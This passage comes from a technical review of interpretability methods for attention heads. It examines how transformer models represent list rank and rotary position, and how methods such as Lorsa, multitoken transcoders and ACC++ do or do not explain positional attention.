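The subspace found with the rank contrast may include some information about the object in question, because in any one prompt the box with the matching rank is also the box that holds that object. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the subspace with objects they had not used to find it.

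The test exchanges part of two boxes' keys. With $P = VV^\top$ as the projection onto a subspace, the key of box $a$ becomes

$$k_a' = k_a + P\,(k_b - k_a) ,$$

and the key of box $b$ changes in the opposite way. If the question is about the spoon, exchanging the rank parts of P and K should move attention from P to K. Over 1,000 test prompts, exchanging either the rank or the lexical part moved some of the attention to the other box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Exchanging random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. The heads therefore use both kinds of information.

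These subspaces don't account for the whole score. Lee and colleagues show the contributions of rank, word and an unexplained remainder for one head on one example, but they give no average over prompts or heads, so the overall size of the remainder is unknown. In the example, the word contributes more than the rank. The rank part also wrongly favours one box and the word part another, and these errors are easy to miss in the final attention weights.

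The analysis doesn't test for the reflexive mechanism. The answer to each question is a box, which comes second in its pair, so one would expect the lexical mechanism to matter more here. Researchers also have to choose in advance what to contrast, so the method can't reveal a signal nobody thought of.

### Does the rank subspace come from the stream or from the rotation?

Both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B use rotary encoding. Lee and colleagues define queries and keys without a rotation, and they don't say whether their experiments use vectors from before or after it is applied. The answer could change what the rank subspace result means.

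Any rank information in a key before the rotation must come from the residual stream, but the rotation then turns each key by an angle that depends on its token position. Because the prompts repeat one sentence pattern, token position rises with rank. If each pair takes seven tokens and one of the head's rotation planes turns by 0.05 radians per token, the keys of neighboring boxes differ by 0.35 radians, and those of the first and last boxes by 2.8. The nine keys would then lie in order along an arc in that plane, even if the residual stream contained no information about rank. A head could select one of them by turning its query to the corresponding angle, as the heads in Urrutia and colleagues' index task do.

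The same uncertainty affects the key swap. Swapping two boxes' keys before the rotation would swap their stored ranks, while swapping them after it might swap their apparent token positions. Either could redirect attention. Varying the amount of filler between the pairs would show which is responsible, because it changes the rotation angles but not the ranks. Dividing the score into parts raises a similar problem, because the parts add up to the model's real score only if they are computed from rotated vectors.

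### Token position, rank or tag?

An experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues gives clearer evidence that the residual stream contains rank. For example, one prompt says "the coin is in box K and the spoon is in box P", and a second prompt gives the same pairs in reverse order. The researchers copied the stream at each box label from the reversed prompt to the same label in the original. The stream at "K" then came from a prompt where K was second, but the token was still first in the original, and its keys were rotated for that position. When asked about the spoon, which is in the second pair, the model tended to answer K, so it must have used the information stored at "K" rather than the token's position. In Gemma-2-2B, the labels hold this information in layers 12 to 19.

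This experiment alone can't show whether the model stores rank or token position, since reversing the pairs changes both. The filler tests by Dai and colleagues suggest that it stores rank, as does the finding that the blur depends more on the number of groups than on the length of the text. The block-swap scores that Urrutia and colleagues measured on a binding task can't distinguish the two either, because swapping two lines swaps both their ranks and their token positions.

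Little evidence supports purely arbitrary tags. Feng and Steinhardt's results fit a rank as well as they fit an unordered tag, and only a rank explains why equal steps along one direction lead through the list in order. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms don't use arbitrary tags, since they depend on which word the text contains.

A rank stored in the residual stream is a derived position feature, like a character count, so a sparse dictionary could in principle represent it. A head that compares stored ranks is content-driven, like a boundary head. The "positional mechanism" therefore works quite differently from a previous-token head in a rotary model.

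None of these four studies shows how a model computes rank from token position or from the earlier items in the list. Feng and Steinhardt set aside how the stored vectors arise, and Dai and colleagues list the question as open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues trace the information only from the list to the answer.

A head might count boxes the way the causal mask lets a head count tokens. It would divide its attention equally among the start of the text and all the box labels so far, and copy a mark from the start that weakens with each box. In a list of twenty, the mark's strength would fall by 0.17 between the first two boxes, but by only 0.002 between the last two. This would explain why the first ranks are clear and the middle ones blurred, but not why the last ranks are clear again, unless the model also counts back from the end or benefits from the last item having only one neighbour.

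A model could instead compute the ranks one at a time, adding one to the rank of the previous pair. Each step needs another layer, so the twentieth pair would get its rank only after 19 layers. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma-2-2B, where the box labels already hold usable ranks by about layer 12.

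## Which methods put position back into the explanation?

Features can represent a rank or character count that is stored in the residual stream. In a rotary previous-token head, however, position enters only when the head rotates its queries and keys. Several methods explain more about attention than a graph with frozen attention does. They differ in where the effect of the rotation appears and in whether a user can see it in the result.

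### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

An attention head can be a poor unit of explanation, because one head may do several unrelated things and several heads may produce one behaviour together. Interpretability researchers call this attention superposition. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, try to undo it by replacing each attention layer with thousands of small heads. They train this replacement, called Lorsa, to predict the layer's output from its input.

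A small head reads one direction $w_v$ of the residual stream and writes along one other direction. Its activation at the query token is a single number,

$$z = \sum_k a_k\, (w_v^\top x_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the attention weight on key token $k$. At each token, Lorsa keeps only the small heads with the highest activations, as a TopK dictionary does with features.

The QK circuits are much larger. He and colleagues found that making them smaller than the original heads' QK circuits badly harmed the replacement, so they kept the full size and let groups of small heads share a QK circuit.

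| Model | Original heads per layer | Small heads per layer | QK circuits per layer | Small heads active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 96 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 256 | 128 |

Both models use rotary encoding, and Lorsa applies the same rotation to its own queries and keys. The score of a small head therefore has the same form as before, $x_q^\top M_\Delta x_k$, with new weights. Position still affects the score through $M_\Delta$, and no feature represents it.

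Users can see its effect in what He and colleagues call the z pattern, which lists each token's term in the sum for $z$. Suppose a small head uses a QK circuit that works like the two-plane previous-token head, and reads a direction with the value 3 at "can" and 0 at every other word. The small head's activation is 0.88 × 3 = 2.64 one token after "can" and 0.103 × 3 = 0.31 seven tokens after it. The z pattern would show that nearly all strong activations come from the previous token, but not why the QK circuit gives the most attention to that position.

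He et al. list two small heads of this kind in Pythia-160M: one in layer 4, described as "previous token is 'can' or 'could'", and one in layer 11, described as "previous token is 'make'". They also list two attention sinks. The descriptions don't show whether the "can" head always attends to the previous token or searches for a nearby "can". Testing it on a text with "can" three tokens back would help distinguish the two.

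Sharing QK circuits could suit previous-token heads well. One circuit could attend one place back while each of the 64 small heads that use it outputs information about a different previous word. Such a circuit would produce groups of heads with no clear relation in meaning. He and colleagues mention groups like this but don't say what they attend to.

### Which features shape a small head's attention?

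To find the features behind a pattern, He and colleagues delete one feature from the queries or the keys, recompute the attention weights, and measure the change with KL divergence. They record the largest change over a million tokens.

One small head in Pythia-160M copies the word "you". After "thank you" has appeared, a second "thank" makes this head attend to the earlier "you". The important query features represent the current token, such as "thank", and the important key features represent "previous token is 'thank'" and "current token is 'you'". The method works here because an earlier layer has already written the previous token's identity into the residual stream.

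The same test would find little for a head that prefers offset 1 whatever the words are. The two-plane construction has no active feature to delete. If a trained dictionary had generic features active at every token, deleting them could flatten the pattern. That would show that the head needs a vector to rotate, but not why it prefers offset 1.

Lorsa's attention patterns may also differ from those of the layer it replaces. He et al. compared the outputs of the two layers and found that Lorsa left 11.3 percent of the variance unexplained when its QK weights were trained from random values, 11.2 percent when they were trained from the original weights, and 12.4 percent when the original weights were kept fixed. The small difference suggests that the original patterns are nearly good enough to reproduce the outputs, but training compares only outputs, so it doesn't require Lorsa to attend to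 the same tokens. If a word occurs at offsets 1 and 5 and both copies have the same vector, attending to either gives the same output.

The small heads also don't correspond one to one with the original heads. In Pythia-160M, about half draw at least 90 percent of their output from a single original head. A quarter need two original heads to reach that share, and the rest need three or more. The small head that copies "you" is split almost evenly between two induction heads in layer 5.

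Explaining a whole behaviour requires linking small heads across layers, such as a previous-token head to the induction head that uses its output. In early attempts, He et al. found no such links between the queries or keys of small heads. They succeeded in a two-layer transformer, where an attribution graph shows how small heads form the induction circuit. They trained transcoders for this model, but found no graphs that involved transcoder features. A later version of the paper, by He, Wang et al. (2026), adds "subtoken induction heads", which match characters instead of whole tokens.

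### Complete replacement models

OpenMOSS, the research group behind Lorsa, has combined it with transcoders so that both the attention layers and the MLPs have sparse replacements, and calls the result a complete replacement model. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents attribution graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B, another rotary model.

Unlike ordinary attribution graphs, these have nodes for the small heads, so an edge between two tokens leads to a specific small head in a specific layer. Selecting a head shows its z pattern and lists the features that contribute most to its attention score, both individually and in query–key pairs. This restores much of what freezing attention leaves out.

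It is less clear whether the lists contain the effect of position. The software's documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, strongly recommends copying the rotary settings from the original model. Its attention formula has no rotation, but the settings include it, so the omission is probably a simplification. Neuronpedia's guide doesn't say whether the listed contributions include the rotation, or what happens to the bias terms. A user could check by comparing the sum of all the contributions with the small head's actual score at several offsets.

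Qwen3 normalises each query and key before rotating them. The divisor for a query depends on every feature active at that query's position, so the attention score is an exact sum over pairs of features only if one holds the divisors fixed.

The number of QK circuits also limits what such a graph can explain. In the documentation's sample settings for Qwen3-1.7B, each layer has 65,536 small heads but only 16 QK circuits, so 4,096 small heads share each attention pattern. OpenMOSS recommends starting from the original model's attention weights. With these settings, Lorsa separates what heads copy far more finely than where they attend, and a shared circuit could be as hard to interpret as an original head.

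### Multitoken transcoders

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, describe another replacement, which takes its attention patterns directly from the original heads. They present the work as preliminary. A multitoken transcoder computes feature activations at each source token, moves them to later tokens, and converts them there into an output. Each feature moves according to its own mixture of the layer's recorded attention patterns,

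$$P_i = c_{i0}\, I + \sum_h c_{ih} A_h .$$

$A_h$ is the pattern of head $h$, and $I$ is a pattern in which every token attends only to itself. The trained weights $c_{ih}$, which can be negative, show how much feature $i$ relies on each head.

Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Features for induction rely mainly on known induction heads. Another group of features, which have similar mixtures of heads, seems to identify the current token's position in its sentence or clause.

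A common positional pattern combines positive attention to the current token with negative attention to the previous one. If a feature's activations at six successive tokens are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, subtracting the previous value from each gives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, −1, which leaves only the changes. Jermyn and colleagues compare this to an edge detector in image processing, though they aren't sure what the model uses it for.

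With each feature restricted to a single head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This supports the idea that attention units are spread over several heads.

The method shows which heads carry a feature, but it takes the attention pattern $A_h$ as given. It can show that a feature relies on a previous-token head, but not why that head attends one place back. Jermyn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call it their biggest remaining question.

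Jermyn and colleagues first trained a wide attention layer to imitate the original. This could in principle have answered the question, but they couldn't resolve the difficulties of training it. They later turned to QK diagonalization, which passes a head's queries and keys through two separate encoders and lets the $i$-th query feature interact only with the $i$-th key feature. In the simplest version, each pair adds the product of its two activations to the attention score. They found no way to reproduce the attention patterns accurately with a small number of such pairs. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all the useful contribution, however many other features they added.

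They suspect that products of single activations are too simple, and rotary position would be one reason. The score of a previous-token head in one plane, for a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, is proportional to

$$\cos\big(g(m-n-1)\big) = \cos\big(g(m-1)\big)\cos(gn) + \sin\big(g(m-1)\big)\sin(gn).$$

This is a sum of two products, so a pair of features with one activation each can't produce it. The activations would also be nonzero at nearly every token, which a sparsity penalty discourages. Jermyn and colleagues don't discuss position as a cause or name the model's encoding, so this explanation is speculative. They plan to try features with several dimensions, and two dimensions would be enough for one plane.

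### Relative attention

Methods based on attention-causal communication (ACC) use the original model rather than a trained replacement. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) look for the information written into tokens that causes a head to attend from one token to another. Their poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, describes this as finding a small set of earlier components and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace.

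A high score doesn't mean much attention if other keys score just as high. ACC therefore compares a key's score with the average of the others. With $n$ keys, the relative attention of key $k$ is

$$r_k = s_k - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne k} s_j .$$

Anything that adds the same amount to every key's score cancels, as it does in softmax. Unlike softmax, the formula for $r_k$ is linear, so $r_k$ splits exactly into contributions from components and directions.

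If a key gets more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. The reverse doesn't hold, as the two-plane previous-token head shows. That head has eight keys, so an equal share is 0.125.

| Offset | Score | Relative attention | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.35 | 4.95 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 20.00 | 10.27 | 0.880 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −12.99 | below 0.001 |
| 7 | 17.86 | 7.82 | 0.103 |

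The current token has clearly positive relative attention but gets less than one percent of the weight. Softmax depends mostly on the highest-scoring keys, while the average also includes keys that score too low to affect the softmax much.

For a head with identical keys, relative attention is closely related to splitting a score into its average over offsets and a remainder. The remainder at offset 1 was 8.98, and multiplying it by 8/7 gives 10.27, apart from rounding. Relative attention therefore keeps the effect of offset if the scores include the rotation, but it doesn't separate that effect from the effect of content when the keys differ in both offset and content.

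### Singular vectors as candidate features

ACC divides the score using a singular value decomposition of the head's QK matrix,

$$M = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad s = \sum_i (x_q^\top u_i)\,\sigma_i\,(v_i^\top x_k).$$

Each term links one direction at the query to one direction at the key. If only a few terms are large, the head is using only a few directions on this input, and these directions are candidate features that can be found without a dictionary.

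This depends on whether a head's singular vectors correspond to the features the model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, tested this in a small artificial model whose features they could observe directly. They trained its attention head to attend whenever one feature was present at the query and another at the key. The trained QK matrix had a single large singular value, and the two singular vectors for that value pointed along those two features. They also proved that this alignment is exact if the features are evenly spread in all directions.

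With 20 pairs of features to match, every feature still aligned with a singular vector. The features the head used also became nearly perpendicular to the rest, which reduces interference. In a version of the artificial model with rotary encoding, alignment could still occur whether or not the desired attention depended on position.

In real models the evidence is indirect, because the true features are unknown. In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors are typically enough to account for the relative attention of heads known to help complete sentences such as the one about Mary and John. The decomposition becomes sparser during training. Randomly rotating the singular vectors without changing the singular values removes the sparsity, so a few large singular values can't explain it. Some of the largest contributions come from the smallest singular values.

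A head with a short list of singular vectors can still be driven by position, however. The two-plane previous-token head needs at most four directions, two for each plane, and its attention doesn't depend on the words.

### How ACC++ handles the rotation

In a rotary model, each offset has its own matrix $M_\Delta$. The original ACC worked with these separately, so it needed a new decomposition for each offset. In ACC++, their improved version, Franco and colleagues move the rotation out of the matrix and into the token vectors. They replace the two stream vectors by

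$$\tilde x_q = W_Q^{+} R_m W_Q x_q, \qquad \tilde x_k = W_K^{+} R_n W_K x_k ,$$

where $W_Q^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W_Q$, which turns a query back into a stream vector that would produce it. Multiplying $\tilde x_q$ by $W_Q$ gives the rotated query, and the same holds for the key, so

$$s = \tilde x_q^\top M\, \tilde x_k .$$

The score is still the model's actual one, and the same decomposition of $M$ now applies to every pair of positions. This step requires $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to have full rank, and Franco and colleagues confirmed that these matrices are well behaved enough in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B.

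ACC++ therefore includes position in its calculations, but in a form that is hard to read. For example, the fast plane of the two-plane head contributes 10 to the score at offset 1, and this can be split between two perpendicular singular directions. For a query at position 8 and a key at position 7, the two contributions are 5.7 and 4.3. If both tokens move one place along the text, the contributions become 0.2 and 9.8. The total stays at 10 because it depends only on the offset, but the split depends on absolute position. A user who compared the two cases might think the head was responding to different features.

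### Attribution through softmax

ACC++ also no longer uses relative attention as a substitute for softmax. It estimates how much each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction contributes to the attention weight itself. To do this, it uses integrated gradients, which raises all the scores gradually from zero to their real values and adds up each pair's effect on the weight along the way. When all scores are zero, every key has equal weight, so the contributions sum to the final weight minus that equal share.

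In the two-plane head at offset 1, relative attention assigns 9.62 of its 10.27 points to the fast plane and 0.64, about 6 percent, to the slow plane. But the slow plane suppresses the strongest competitor, at offset 7. Without the slow plane, the previous token's weight would fall from 0.88 to 0.59. Integrated gradients assigns the slow plane about 28 percent, which better reflects its importance.

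ACC++ then removes candidates in order of their contribution until the attention weight drops below a threshold. For the sentences with two names, Franco and colleagues set this threshold at 2.5 times an equal share of the attention. They trace each removed candidate back to the component that wrote it and repeat the process there. This builds a circuit for the prompt from a single run of the model.

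The circuits are much smaller than those of the original ACC, especially in the larger rotary model. The table gives averages for the sentences with two names.

| Model | Encoding | Edges with ACC | Edges with ACC++ | Signals with a usable description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned vectors | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | Rotary | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Rotary | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

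Each edge carries a signal, which is what one component writes along the selected directions. A language model described the signals from examples, and Franco and colleagues counted a description as usable if a second model could use it to tell strong examples from random ones. The two rotary models have lower shares of usable descriptions, but the three models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't establish that rotation is the reason. The formula for finding examples also omits the rotation. If the search does too, it selects examples for a rotary head without regard to offset.

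Deleting the selected signals from the model often changed its performance on the task, while deleting random ones had a much weaker effect. This is good evidence that the signals matter, but the experiment doesn't test whether a description has captured a head's preference for an offset.

For a first-layer previous-token head, the circuit could even be misleading. The only earlier component is the token embedding, so the trace from "Sally" to "Aunt" would contain an edge from the embedding of "Aunt". Removing the part of that embedding shared by all token embeddings would stop the head from attending to "Aunt", but the head would attend just as strongly to any other word in that position. One would discover this only by tracing the head in several texts or by inserting a word between "Aunt" and "Sally".

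### The positions that ACC and ACC++ reveal

The clearest positional signal that Franco and colleagues describe comes from GPT-2, which doesn't use rotary position embeddings. In the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the model should answer "Kelly". Four heads write a signal into "Kelly", described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same signal into "to", and head 9.9 then attends from "to" to "Kelly" because the signals match. The signal is also strong for the "2" after a "1" in computer code, and for a "y" after an "x".

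When the answer is the first of the two names, head 9.9 can't use this signal. In the prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", it receives more general signals about parallel structure instead. GPT-2's circuits fall into two clear groups by the order of the names, while Pythia's depend more on the wording.

"Second item" is a rank stored in the residual stream, like the ordering IDs in lists of boxes. ACC++ found this rank without anyone choosing a contrast in advance, which the contrastive covariance method requires. But a sparse dictionary could have found it too, so this finding doesn't show that ACC++ can explain position applied inside the attention score.

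The original ACC also reveals what Franco and Crovella call control signals, which produce attention sinks. They found these signals at the key in GPT-2 and at the query in Gemma-2 2B. The GPT-2 result agrees with Ran-Milo and colleagues, who traced a large positional signal to the first token.

### Fewer connections, and tests on single heads

One could also simplify the model by training it further with a penalty on the attention connections it uses. This would leave fewer heads and edges to explain, and one could list the feature pairs for each. But if a rotary previous-token head remained, its preference for offset 1 would still come from the rotation, so the list of feature pairs would not show it.

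A few examples aren't enough to call a head positional. In *HeadVis*, Luger and colleagues examined a Haiku head that could look like a previous-token head if tested only on "interpretability" and "1776", but it also measures the width of lines.

Their test changed the year but kept the offset at 1, and it showed that content matters. The complementary test would keep the year and move its two tokens apart. Without changing the text, one could instead take an open model with rotary position embeddings and switch off the rotations in that head alone, as Mannes and colleagues did in image models.

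The table compares how far each method gets with position.

| Method | Treatment of rotation | Comparison across keys | Causal test | Published positional example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorsa | Applies the original rotation inside each small head | Softmax, within the replacement | Deletes features from the replacement's queries or keys | "Previous token is 'can' or 'could'" |
| Complete replacement models | As in Lorsa, but unspecified for the lists of feature pairs | Unspecified for the lists | None described by Neuronpedia | None described by Neuronpedia |
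| Multitoken transcoders | Included in the recorded patterns, unexplained | Included in the recorded patterns | None reported | Current token minus previous token |
| ACC | Uses a separate matrix for each offset | One key against the average of the others | Changes signals and measures task performance | Attention sinks |
| ACC++ | Moves the rotation into the token vectors | Full softmax | Removes signals and measures attention and task performance | "Second item in a parallel pair", in GPT-2 |
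| HeadVis | Unknown, as Haiku's encoding is not public | Measures the head's real attention | Varies the year in a fixed prompt | A head that attends one token back in some contexts |
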